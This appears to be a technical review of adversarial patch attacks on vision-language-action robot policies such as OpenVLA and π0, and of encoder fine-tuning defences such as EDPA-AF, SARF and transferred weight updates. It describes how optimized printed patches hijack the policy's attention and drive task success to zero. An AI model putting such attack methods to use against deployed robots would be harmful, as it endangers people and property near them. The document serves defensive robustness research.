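The 200-step example assumes that errors are independent, but a patch that stays in view pushes the robot in related ways at every step. Wu and colleagues' comparison with random errors of the same size is evidence that this dependence between errors matters.

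### Worst-case value

A Markov decision process is the standard model of acting over time. The policy chooses an action $a$ in a state $s$, the world moves to a new state with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the policy receives a reward $r$. The policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1. There are two ways to add an adversary:

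$$V^{\text{world}}_{\pi}(s) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \qquad V^{\text{obs}}_{\pi}(s) = \min_{\nu(s) \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{\pi \circ \nu}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

People use "robust reinforcement learning" for two different models, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing them. In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary chooses the worst world from a set $\mathcal{P}$, which might include heavier bowls or slippery tables, and the policy observes its state correctly. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) uses this model. The state-adversarial version comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In this version, the world behaves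 normally, but the adversary replaces the observed state with another from an allowed set $B(s)$, and the policy acts on the false state.

A printed patch is a physical object, but it affects the policy through the camera, so it counts as a visual perturbation. Guo and colleagues' perturbations include both visual ones, such as motion blur, and physical ones, such as external forces. Their formal definition of robustness averages over perturbations instead of taking the minimum, so a policy can score high even if it always fails under one of them.

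Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that when the adversary controls observations, there may be no policy that is best in every state. They also proved that the loss of value is at most a constant times the largest change that an allowed perturbation causes in the policy's action probabilities. This bound supports penalizing differences between clean and perturbed outputs, as TRADES does, but it is a very weak guarantee. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while the most a policy can lose is 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no action's probability changes by more than about half a percentage point. For a policy that outputs exact numbers, such as OpenVLA-OFT, any change in the output counts as the maximum change in probability.

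*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more hopeful result. If the adversary can never change which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust one, so robustness doesn't have to reduce performance when there is no attack. Guo and colleagues make a similar assumption about the inputs they perturb. The assumption is reasonable for mild blur but fails when a patch hides the object the robot needs. The proof also assumes a finite set of actions, which OpenVLA has and π0 doesn't.

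### The recoveries missing from demonstrations

Both minimums are over whole futures, so to estimate them a training algorithm needs information about where a wrong action leads and what the policy could still achieve from there. A simulator can supply this, but a fixed set of demonstrations mostly can't. The offline method in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* needs data that cover the situations an optimal policy would reach, and an attack may produce states far from those.

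Adding a patch to a recorded frame changes the image but leaves the arm where the demonstrator put it. Training on such frames can teach a policy to stay on the demonstrated path while the patch is visible, but it provides no examples of returning to that path from, say, five centimetres away.

Guo and colleagues blame this gap for π0's sensitivity to action noise. Noise of 2.5% of the allowed range lowered its success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. Researchers often use at least that much noise in reinforcement learning. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Demonstrations must also contain some useful corrections, because otherwise policies could hardly recover from random errors as often as Wu and colleagues found.

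### Predictions to check

1. Clean success need not fall. It could rise when demonstrations are scarce, and it should fall most when the policy depended heavily on cues that the attack can fake.
2. A clean loss should be larger on long tasks. Raising the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 0.2% per step costs about 9 points over 100 steps, 15 over 200 and 22 over 400.
3. Protection should weaken outside the trained set, for example with larger patches or a different camera. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues' argument about edges suggests looking for new errors there, while the shared encoder is a reason to test unrelated tasks too.
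4. Training for stability under reworded instructions could make a policy less responsive to changes that matter. The Goal suite should reveal this best.
5. Training on patched demonstrations should help a robot stay on course more than it helps one return. Training on states that attacks produce should do better at the latter, though Wu and colleagues' adapter showed no clear advantage.

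## Simulation trials: adversarial fine-tuning of the vision encoder alone

Retraining only the vision encoder can make a VLA policy more robust to patches with little compute. EDPA-AF, the defence that Xu and colleagues published with the EDPA attack, trains the encoder to produce the same features whether or not a patch is in view. A later method, Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF), also trains it to keep the policy's attention where it would be without the patch. Both raise OpenVLA's success rate under attack well above zero, but published results differ on how much EDPA-AF helps.

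### What encoder-only training saves

Li and colleagues describe the encoder as the main route by which adversarial image changes enter a VLA policy. It is also a small part of the policy. OpenVLA's developers say its encoder has about 600 million of the model's 7 billion parameters.

Training a weight takes much more memory than just using it. Adam, the optimizer Xu and colleagues use, needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight it changes. At four bytes per number, these take about 7 gigabytes for OpenVLA's encoder and 84 for the whole model. Adapters can also reduce the memory needed to train the whole model, so saving memory isn't by itself a decisive reason to train only the encoder.

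The larger benefit is reduced computation. EDPA-AF compares features before they enter the language backbone, so neither the backbone nor the action head has to run during training. Training needs images and instructions but not the demonstrated actions. The fine-tuned encoder then replaces the original in the policy, which runs as fast as before.

Papers mostly report the compute for this training as a number of steps. Xu and colleagues train for 50,000 steps with 16 images per step, or 800,000 images counting repeats. If a LIBERO suite has about 50,000 frames, that is about 16 passes through the data. OpenVLA has a separate fine-tuned model for each of the four suites, so adversarially training the vision encoder for all of them takes four such runs.

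With the rest of the policy frozen, the encoder can learn to produce features that the backbone can already use, but the policy can't learn new movements, including the recoveries missing from the demonstrations.

### Robust CLIP encoders

The idea comes from work on vision-language models that don't control robots. Many of these models use the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. In 2023, Mao and colleagues published TeCoA, a method for hardening this encoder against adversarial attacks. It alters a labelled image to fool the encoder, then trains the encoder until the altered image's vector matches the text of the correct label better than the text of any other label.

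FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels. It only asks the encoder to keep producing the original features:

$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| g_\omega(x_i+\delta_i) - g_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $g_\omega$ is the encoder in training, $g_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the frozen original, and $\delta_i$ is the most harmful change to image $x_i$ that alters no colour value by more than $\epsilon$. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) explains that this objective is attractive because a larger model can use the new encoder with little loss of ordinary performance, since the features still match those the larger model was trained on.

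The *Robust CLIP* experiments tested this by replacing the encoders of two vision-language models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, without retraining either model's projector or language model. FARE did better than TeCoA at describing images and answering questions about them, with and without an attack. The version trained on changes of up to 2/255 stayed very close to the original encoder on clean images. A later comparison, *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), found that TeCoA was stronger on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and FARE elsewhere. Robot control is more like the tasks where FARE was stronger, since a policy needs many details of a scene that a class label leaves out.

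There seems to be no published test of a ready-made TeCoA or FARE encoder inside a VLA policy. Swapping one into OpenVLA would not be simple, because its projector takes features from both DINOv2 and SigLIP. OpenVLA's encoder was also fine-tuned on robot data, so even a robust version of SigLIP would produce features that the rest of the policy was not trained on. The ready-made encoders are trained to resist faint changes to the whole frame, which are a different threat from a small patch in any colours.

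*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) used FARE to train the encoder of a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change. When the encoder was trained on frames from the task, the predictor's fidelity, measured by cosine similarity, was 0.89. With ImageNet photographs alone, it was 0.04, and the encoder was also less robust. An equal mixture of the two did almost as well as task frames alone. If VLA policies behave similarly, their encoders will need robust training on images of the robot's own workspace, not just on ordinary photographs.

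### EDPA-AF step by step

EDPA-AF applies much the same idea as FARE to robot images and patches. Its loss has two terms:

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}}\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\alpha_2\,\big\|\mathcal{E}(v)-\mathcal{E}_0(v)\big\|_2^2 + (1-\alpha_2)\,\big\|\mathcal{E}(v\oplus\delta)-\mathcal{E}_0(v)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

$\mathcal{E}_0$ is the policy's original encoder, $\mathcal{E}$ is the copy in training, $v$ is a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ is the same image with the patch pasted in. The first term keeps the features of clean images close to their original values. The second pulls the features of patched images towards those of the clean ones. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha_2$ to 0.5, which weights the terms equally. They count the projector as part of the encoder, so the loss compares the vectors that the language backbone would receive.

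Training runs as follows:

1. Make two copies of the encoder and freeze one as the reference. Fill a patch of 50 by 50 pixels with random colours.
2. Draw 16 images and their instructions from the robot data and paste the patch into each image.
3. Improve the patch by one attack step of size 2/255 against the current encoder.
4. Update the encoder by one step to reduce the two-term loss, then return to step 2 with the slightly better patch.
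5. Every 1,000 steps, throw the patch away and start again from random colours. Stop after 50,000 steps.

Step 3 uses EDPA as the attack, with a weight of 0.8 on moving the image's features away from their clean values and 0.2 on disturbing their match with the instruction. The attacker and the defender therefore optimize different losses, whereas both use the same loss in the formula from Mądry and colleagues. A patch could in principle do well on the attack's loss without being the worst possible patch for the defence's loss.

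Resetting the patch prevents the encoder from learning to ignore only a single pattern. Over the run, the encoder sees 50 patches, each of which starts as noise and becomes more harmful. At 2/255 per step, a colour value needs about 128 steps to cross its full range, so patches are still fairly close to noise for roughly the first eighth of each cycle. Each patch gets at most 1,000 steps of optimization, whereas an EDPA patch made for an attack can get 50,000. The encoder may therefore see few patches as strong as the ones it will face in testing.

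The second term also requires the encoder to produce the features of whatever lies behind the patch, which is sometimes impossible. OpenVLA's encoder divides its image into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and has to do this for the 16 to 25 squares that the patch touches. This is feasible when the patch hides an empty stretch of table that appears in thousands of other training frames. If it hides the bowl, the encoder can only estimate the features from the rest of the image. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training on such images could make the encoder worse.

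### Attacked success after EDPA-AF

Xu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA only, with 50 episodes per task and three random seeds. On average, EDPA-AF reduced the failure rate under EDPA from 100% to 65.8%. The table gives success rates under attack before and after fine-tuning, including for UADA and UPA, the two attacks by Wang and colleagues.

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
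|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA | 0% → 60.6% | 0% → 41.4% | 0% → 26.1% | 0% → 8.8% | 0% → 34.2% |
| UADA | 1.1% → 34.6% | 7.5% → 41.2% | 1.4% → 8.4% | 0.4% → 2.6% | 2.6% → 21.7% |
| UPA | 0.9% → 53.4% | 7.9% → 56.1% | 1.1% → 31.7% | 0.4% → 13.3% | 2.6% → 38.6% |
| Random | 65.2% → 80.6% | 60.8% → 84.0% | 62.1% → 77.0% | 25.1% → 49.8% | 53.3% → 72.9% |

After hardening, the random patch lowered the policy's success rate by less than half a point compared with no patch, so the encoder had learned to almost entirely disregard ordinary obstructions. This is easier in LIBERO than in a real kitchen, because each suite has only ten tasks and the encoder sees the same backgrounds repeatedly. An optimized patch of the same size still caused about two-thirds of episodes to fail, so EDPA-AF only partly protects the policy against the patch's pattern.

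Some protection carried over to attacks not used in training. The hardened policy did slightly better against UPA than against EDPA, but much worse against UADA, which pushes the predicted action as far as possible from the correct one. EDPA-AF treats all feature errors alike, regardless of their effect on the action. An attack that targets the errors that most affect movement could therefore find weaknesses that the training loss barely reflects.

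Under EDPA, the hardened policy kept 74% of its own clean success on Spatial, 50% on Object, 34% on Goal and 17% on Long. Compounding errors should make Long the hardest suite, but they explain only part of its gap with Spatial. Episodes on Long can run about 2.4 times as many steps, so if the patch carried the same risk at every step on both suites, a policy that kept 74% on Spatial would keep about 49% on Long. Longer tasks must also contain riskier steps, or errors must become more dangerous as they accumulate.

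The policy kept only a third of its clean success on Goal, even though Goal's episodes are much shorter than Long's. In Goal, the robot may be asked to do any of ten tasks in the same scene, so it depends more on connecting the words to the right part of the image. EDPA attacks that connection, and EDPA-AF's loss does not involve the instruction. This could explain the weak result, though no experiment has isolated the cause.

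Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they optimized the test patches against the original encoder or the hardened one. The table could therefore cover fixed attacks, adaptive attacks or both, which matters when comparing it with later work.

### Attention hijacking and the AGSD patch

Matching features may be an inefficient way to protect a policy, because some feature errors matter much more than others. A transformer such as OpenVLA's backbone uses attention weights to set how much each part of its input counts. When it produces an action token, it scores every image vector for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so more weight on one part of the image leaves less for the rest.

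The conversion from scores to attention weights is exponential, so a few vectors can receive most of the weight. If all 256 image vectors have the same score, each gets 0.4% of the attention. Raising one vector's score by 6 would give it 61%. A patch that covers a small area can therefore dominate the information that reaches the action, even though the rest of the image is untouched.

Xu and colleagues had already seen signs of this. They placed patches in the top-left corner of OpenVLA's input image and measured attention from the instruction's words to the image. A random patch changed little, but an EDPA patch shifted attention from the robot arm and the relevant objects to the patch, in both the first and last layers.

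*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* calls this failure attention hijacking and focuses on the attention of the action tokens, since they determine the movement. The paper introduces an attack that targets this attention directly, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD). The main part of its objective is to increase the action tokens' attention to the patch, averaged over the last three relevant layers. Two smaller parts resemble EDPA's two aims. Unlike EDPA, AGSD needs access to the backbone's attention weights.

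AGSD also has to work on a printed object, so at every step the optimizer rotates the patch by up to 30 degrees, changes its size by up to 10%, moves it around the image and slightly alters the perspective and lighting. This technique is called expectation over transformation because it optimizes the patch's average performance over all these variations.

Against undefended policies, AGSD was at least as strong as EDPA. Both reduced OpenVLA to 0% success. OpenVLA-OFT's average success was 2.3% under AGSD and 35.2% under EDPA, while π0's was 37.5% under AGSD and 53.9% under EDPA. The paper presents these results as evidence that the attack transfers between architectures. But some of its example patches were optimized for OpenVLA-OFT, so part of the result may come from attacking that model directly.

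A patch optimized for only the attention part of the objective still caused many failures, though one optimized for the full objective caused the most. So drawing attention to the patch is enough to do serious harm. But a patch that corrupts features will usually disturb attention too, so some successful patches may work mainly in other ways.

### SARF's three losses

SARF trains the encoder with a teacher and a student. Both start as the same policy. The teacher stays frozen and sees the clean image, while the student sees the patched one and has a trainable encoder. The total loss is:

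$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SARF}} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pcad}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}$$

The feature loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$, is one minus the average cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's feature vectors. It serves roughly the same purpose as EDPA-AF's loss, but it compares only the vectors' directions, not their lengths.

The attention distillation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pcad}}$, compares where the two policies' action tokens attend. For each action token and attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel), it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the student's and the teacher's attention weights over the image. The divergence is zero when the weights are identical and grows as they differ more. A student that attends to the patch while its teacher attends to the gripper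 gets a large penalty.

The geometric loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}$, protects relations between parts of the image. For every pair of squares $i$ and $j$, it compares the similarity of their features in the student, $G^S_{ij}$, with the same similarity in the teacher, $G^T_{ij}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,(G^S_{ij}-G^T_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}+\epsilon}, \qquad M_{ij}=(m_i m_j)^2$$

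Here $m_i$ is the most attention that square $i$ gets from any word of the instruction in the teacher, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant to prevent division by zero. If two squares each get half as much attention as another pair, their relation has a sixteenth of the weight in the loss. The loss therefore depends mostly on objects relevant to the instruction and little on the background.

The feature loss would be enough by itself if the student's features matched the teacher's exactly, because the backbone is frozen and the attention would then match too. In practice, the match is never exact. If 20 of the 256 feature vectors became unrelated to their clean versions and the rest still matched exactly, the feature loss would be only 0.08, but those 20 vectors could attract most of the attention. Attention distillation provides a much stronger training signal for correcting them.

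This extra guidance makes training more computationally demanding. Attention weights exist only inside the language backbone, so SARF has to run the backbone for both teacher and student and send gradients back through the student's copy. SARF still changes only the encoder, and the finished policy takes no extra computation to run, but training loses the savings that let EDPA-AF use so little computation.

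SARF's results are much better than those in Xu and colleagues' table. With SARF, OpenVLA averaged 72.6% success under EDPA, 73.2% under UADA and 74.0% under UPA, all within four percentage points of its clean success rate. Under EDPA, it completed 83.5% of episodes on Spatial, 86.4% on Object, 74.6% on Goal and 46.0% on Long. The policy also resisted AGSD patches re-optimized against it, whereas EDPA-AF gave almost no protection from AGSD.

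On all four suites, success falls in the same order: no patch, random patch, UPA, UADA, EDPA, AGSD. This consistency is odd because the gaps between neighbours are often smaller than the stated errors, so one would expect chance to swap a few of them. That makes an independent replication especially desirable.

### Removing one loss at a time

The SARF paper includes an ablation on Spatial, in which the researchers trained the encoder without some of the losses. The success rates below are converted from failure rates.

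| Training losses | No patch | Random patch | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended policy) | 85.8% | 64.2% | 0% |
| All three | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| Without attention distillation | 85.8% | 55.4% | 12.5% |
| Without the geometric loss | 86.0% | 78.5% | 64.2% |
| Without the feature loss | 68.4% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| Attention distillation only | 65.3% | 58.9% | 45.6% |
| Geometric loss only | 62.1% | 40.2% | 18.4% |

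Removing attention distillation raised the failure rate under AGSD from 17.0% to 87.5%, by far the largest effect of removing any one loss. Removing the feature loss made the policy worse even when no patch was present, because nothing kept the encoder's features close to those the frozen backbone could use. For the same reason, attention distillation alone was not enough.

This is good evidence that attention distillation protects against AGSD, but the test favours it because AGSD is designed to maximize the action tokens' attention to the patch, and attention distillation penalizes the policy when that attention moves. The researchers did not repeat the ablation with EDPA or UADA, so it is unknown how much the attention loss contributes against attacks with other objectives.

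The random-patch result is also hard to reconcile with EDPA-AF's. Without attention distillation, SARF left the policy at 55.4% success, lower than with no defence. EDPA-AF has no attention loss either, yet it reached 80.6% on the same suite with a random patch. Matching features can evidently make a policy robust to simple obstructions when the loss is set up well. EDPA-AF compares the full vectors and has a separate term for clean images, and either difference might matter. The ablation therefore shows that SARF needs its attention loss, but it doesn't establish the paper's broader claim that stabilizing attention is far more effective than matching features.

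*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026), by two of the researchers behind SARF, adds a fourth loss to that method. Once a patch had captured the policy's attention, it tended to keep it for many steps, so *VLAGuard* trains on windows of four consecutive frames and uses the added loss to compare how the student's and teacher's attention changes from one frame to the next. With a smoother version of the AGSD patch, this raised average success from 71.4% to 74.1%. The standard errors were 1.8 and 1.1 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

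VLAGuard should not count as independent confirmation of SARF. Several figures in its ablation table are identical to SARF's, including the 87.5% failure rate without attention distillation. SARF reports those figures for the Spatial suite alone, but the results for the complete method in VLAGuard's table match its averages over all four suites. VLAGuard's results for EDPA-AF also conflict with Xu and colleagues' original ones, and the discrepancy looks like a copying error.

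### Two sets of figures for EDPA-AF

SARF's advantage over EDPA-AF depends on which EDPA-AF results one believes. The SARF paper reports an average success rate of 34.2% for EDPA-AF under EDPA, as Xu and colleagues did. All 20 of its average results for EDPA-AF with no patch, a random patch, UADA, UPA and EDPA match theirs to the decimal. New trials would almost never reproduce 20 averages so exactly, so the SARF paper's results for EDPA-AF are probably not a separate replication.

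Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, later reported much higher figures in their study of reusing defences across tasks. Under EDPA, OpenVLA with EDPA-AF completed 60.4% of Goal episodes and 27.6% of Long episodes, compared with the 26.1% and 8.8% that Xu and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 episodes per condition, which gives a standard error of about two points, so chance can't explain the 34-point gap on Goal.

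The most likely explanation is that the two teams made their patches differently. Zhang and colleagues optimized theirs against the original policy unless they labelled a result as adaptive, and they did not label these results that way. If Xu and colleagues optimized theirs against the hardened encoder, their attack would have been stronger and the policy success rates they reported lower. An adaptive attack can make a difference of this size. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it roughly halved a hardened OpenVLA-OFT's success on Long.

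Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and some details don't fit it well. On Goal, re-optimizing the patch lowered the hardened OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only about 11 points, far less than 34. The later paper's figure for SARF under AGSD on Long is also identical to the one the SARF paper describes as adaptive, so the two papers may not use the label consistently. Differences in the basic test set-up seem too small to be responsible. Xu and colleagues measured 73.1% clean success for the original OpenVLA on Goal, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 79.2%, the same figure *Failing Forward* (2026) lists for OpenVLA. The two teams' clean figures for the hardened policy are identical.

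SARF's lead over EDPA-AF depends considerably on which figures are used. Under EDPA, the lead is 48.5 points on Goal and 37.2 on Long with Xu and colleagues' figures, but 14.2 and 18.4 with the later ones. The later figures make EDPA-AF look like a reasonable defence against the attack it was trained on rather than a weak one, though SARF still does better.

Zhang and colleagues also applied EDPA-AF to two policies that Xu and colleagues had attacked but not hardened. The next table gives both policies' success under fixed EDPA patches, which were applied to both cameras on OpenVLA-OFT.

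| Policy | Suite | Original | With EDPA-AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 0% | 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 22.2% | 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| π0 | Goal | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| π0 | Long | 32.8% | 72.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 recovered almost all of their clean success on Goal and about nine-tenths of it on Long, while OpenVLA recovered about three-quarters on Goal and about half on Long. A second camera may help OpenVLA-OFT and π0, even when both views contain a patch, because the two patches hide different things. Those two policies also receive the robot's own position, which no patch can alter. The comparison isn't exact, since the hardened π0 was a single model trained on all four suites.

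Testing a patch in only one camera's view can badly understate the risk to OpenVLA-OFT. On Long, the original policy completed 68.4% of episodes with a patch in the main camera's view and 48.2% with one in the wrist camera's, but only 10.0% with both. After EDPA-AF, the corresponding figures were 86.8%, 90.8% and 85.2%. The combined attack then lowered completion by only 1.6 points more than the attack on the main camera alone, at least for patches made before the hardening.

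## Simulation trials: transferring a hardened encoder's weight change to other tasks

Hardening OpenVLA or OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA-AF takes a separate run of 50,000 training steps for each LIBERO suite. To avoid repeating that work, Zhang and colleagues hardened the encoders of the Spatial and Object policies, then added the resulting weight changes to the encoders of the Goal and Long policies, without any adversarial training on Goal or Long. Against fixed EDPA patches, the Goal and Long policies were almost as well protected as if they had been hardened directly.

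### Defence updates

Let $\theta_i$ be the weights of the original vision encoder for suite $i$, and $\theta_i^R$ its weights after hardening. The defence update is the difference between them, and transferring it to a target policy $T$ takes one addition per weight:

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^R - \theta_i, \qquad \theta_T^{\text{new}} = \theta_T + \Delta_i$$

The rest of the policy stays as it was. The procedure needs the target policy's weights but no images from its task.

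Adding only the weight difference to the Goal policy's encoder keeps what that encoder had learned about its own tasks. Copying the whole hardened Spatial encoder into the Goal policy would be simpler, but it would erase that learning. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that image classifiers built on a robust network's feature extractor stayed robust on new problems without further adversarial training.

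The arithmetic comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and called the result a task vector. Adding two such vectors to one image model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models. They also used task vectors to complete analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". In defence transfer, the original Spatial encoder is to the hardened Spatial encoder as the original Goal encoder is to the hardened Goal encoder we want.

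Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, applied the idea to robustness against noise, blur and other ordinary image corruptions. Plain subtraction did not work well, so they first had to remove the part of the robust model's weight change that pointed the same way as ordinary training. They had trained their standard and robust models separately from a shared pretrained network. EDPA-AF instead starts from the finished policy and penalizes changes to its clean features, so the weight difference should contain little besides the hardening. This is probably why VLA policies don't need the removal step.

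### Why a defence might carry over

Policies for different suites seem to share a weakness. Xu and colleagues optimized EDPA patches on Spatial and tried them on the other three suites. OpenVLA failed every episode. OpenVLA-OFT completed 28.2% of episodes on Goal and 38.6% on Long, compared with 19.2% and 13.6% when the patches were optimized on those suites. A single correction might therefore help the encoders of all these policies.

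Skills are much harder to combine. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged the task vectors of OpenVLA's four LIBERO policies, and the resulting policy failed every episode. When they merged only the vision encoder and projector, the average success rate was 44.2%, compared with 76.5% for the separate policies.

Defence updates have two advantages here. EDPA-AF preserves clean features, so its update should interfere less with a policy's skills. The update is also applied to the target policy's own fine-tuned encoder, whereas Fu and colleagues replaced that encoder with a blend of four.

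### Averaging two updates and restoring the length

With several hardened source policies, the obvious approach is to average their updates. The trouble is that averaging makes the update smaller whenever the sources disagree. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector (SN-TRV), keeps the direction of the average but stretches it to the average length of the source updates:

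$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Delta_i, \qquad r_{\text{src}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|\Delta_i\|_2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{SN}} = \frac{r_{\text{src}}}{\|\bar\Delta\|_2}\,\bar\Delta$$

Here $M$ is the number of sources, and the norm $\|\Delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes.

For OpenVLA-OFT, the Spatial and Object updates have an average length of 10.60 and a cosine similarity of 0.094, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular. The published figures fit two updates of almost equal length, so the length of their average is

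$$\|\bar\Delta\|_2 \approx 10.60\,\sqrt{\frac{1+0.094}{2}} \approx 7.84$$

SN-TRV multiplies the average by 10.60/7.84, or about 1.352. This factor would have been 1 if the two updates had pointed the same way and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414, if they had been perpendicular.

The cosine of 0.094 between the updates is far larger than the roughly 0.00004 typical of two random directions among 600 million weights. The updates therefore have something in common, although most of each is specific to its source.

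The same geometry shows how much of each defence remains. The plain average moves the encoder only 55% as far in the direction of the Spatial update as the Spatial update itself does, and the same holds for Object. SN-TRV raises this to 74%. Of all updates with length 10.60, the SN-TRV update has the smallest total squared distance to the two sources. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a geometric property, not a guarantee of robustness.

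### Attacked success on OpenVLA-OFT

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT with fixed EDPA patches in both cameras' views. (SN-TRV kept its lead over the plain average when Zhang and colleagues re-optimized the patches, though success was lower for both.)

| Change to the encoder | Length of update | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update | about 10.6 | 87.2% | 68.6% |
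| Object update | about 10.6 | 80.0% | 60.6% |
| Plain average | 7.84 | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| SN-TRV | 10.60 | 95.4% | 79.4% |
| EDPA-AF on the target suite | not reported | 96.2% | 85.2% |

Most importantly, the Spatial update alone gave 88% of EDPA-AF's improvement on Goal and 78% of its improvement on Long, without any averaging or rescaling. SN-TRV raised these shares to 99% and 92%.

The plain average did worse than the Spatial update on both suites, even though it drew on twice as much adversarial training. SN-TRV has exactly the same direction as the average but a different length, and it did 18.8 points better on Goal and 17.4 points better on Long, so the average did poorly mostly because of its length.

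Zhang and colleagues also tested keeping only the parts of the weight change on which the Spatial and Object updates agreed. They divided the encoder into 53 groups of weights, ranked the 51 groups that had changed according to how well the two updates agreed, and kept the average update in the top 26. Success under attack was 80.8% on Goal and 58.2% on Long. Scaling up this reduced update to length 10.60 raised the success rates to 89.4% and 70.6%, still well below SN-TRV.

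The groups with less agreement therefore seem to provide useful protection too. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because reaching the full length with half the groups meant multiplying their changes by 1.94, which may have been too much for those layers.

One multiplier may also not suit the whole encoder. *MAGIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some layers of merged image models are very sensitive to scaling, especially upwards, and argued for adjusting each layer separately. A version of this method that needs no data reached 84.2% on Goal and 68.8% on Long, so the single multiplier did better here. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only one configuration of it, and a better-tuned one might close the gap.

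### How far to move the weights

Ilharco and colleagues choose the multiplier for a task vector by trying several on held-out data. SN-TRV calculates it from the source updates alone, so finding a good value doesn't require attacking the target policy. To check the calculated value, Zhang and colleagues applied the average update at five scales, again under the fixed two-camera attack. The table's third column is calculated from the reported cosine, assuming the two source updates are equally long.

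| Multiplier | Length of update | Share of each source update retained | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 7.84 | 55% | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| 1.25 | 9.80 | 68% | 91.8% | 74.6% |
| 1.352 (SN-TRV) | 10.60 | 74% | 95.4% | 79.4% |
| 1.414 | 11.09 | 77% | 93.6% | 76.2% |
| 2 (sum of both updates) | 15.68 | 109% | 74.2% | 54.4% |

Doubling the average of the two source updates applies both in full, but it protected the policy less than the Spatial update alone. Clean success also fell, and the encoder moved 48% farther from its original weights than hardening on either source had moved it. At that distance, the damage to the encoder evidently outweighs the extra protection.

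SN-TRV's multiplier gave the best results of the five, but its lead over 1.414 was only 1.8 points on Goal and 3.2 on Long, which could easily be chance. The sweep shows that multipliers of around 1.25 to 1.4 work well for these two sources, but not that the formula would find the right multiplier for others. For example, the formula would give 1.05 for two equally long updates with a cosine of 0.8, and nobody has tested whether such a small multiplier would be best.

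Combining more sources could also be a problem. SN-TRV would retain only half of each update if it combined four perpendicular updates of equal length, and only a third if it combined nine. The published simulations never combine more than two.

With a patch in the main camera's view only, the undefended Goal policy completed 88.8% of episodes. The plain average lowered this to 84.4%, while SN-TRV raised it to 97.0%. The drop might be chance, but the rise isn't, which is surprising because SN-TRV moves the weights just 35% farther than the plain average in the same direction. A neural network's behavior can change that steeply, but the surprising result makes replication by another group more valuable.

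### OpenVLA and π0

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on OpenVLA and π0, computing new updates for each policy. The table gives attacked success under EDPA.

| Policy | Suite | Original | Spatial update | SN-TRV | EDPA-AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0% | 57.0% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 0% | 12.6% | 27.4% | 27.6% |
| π0 | Goal | 49.6% | 85.6% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
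| π0 | Long | 32.8% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 72.6% |

SN-TRV came within about a point of EDPA-AF in all four cases, a gap too small to distinguish from sampling error. Combining two sources helped most for OpenVLA on Long, where it more than doubled the success rate of the Spatial update alone. On Goal, the Spatial update alone did nearly as well as the combination. These comparisons hold only within the one paper, because Xu and colleagues report much lower figures for EDPA-AF on OpenVLA, which would make the transferred defence look better than direct hardening.

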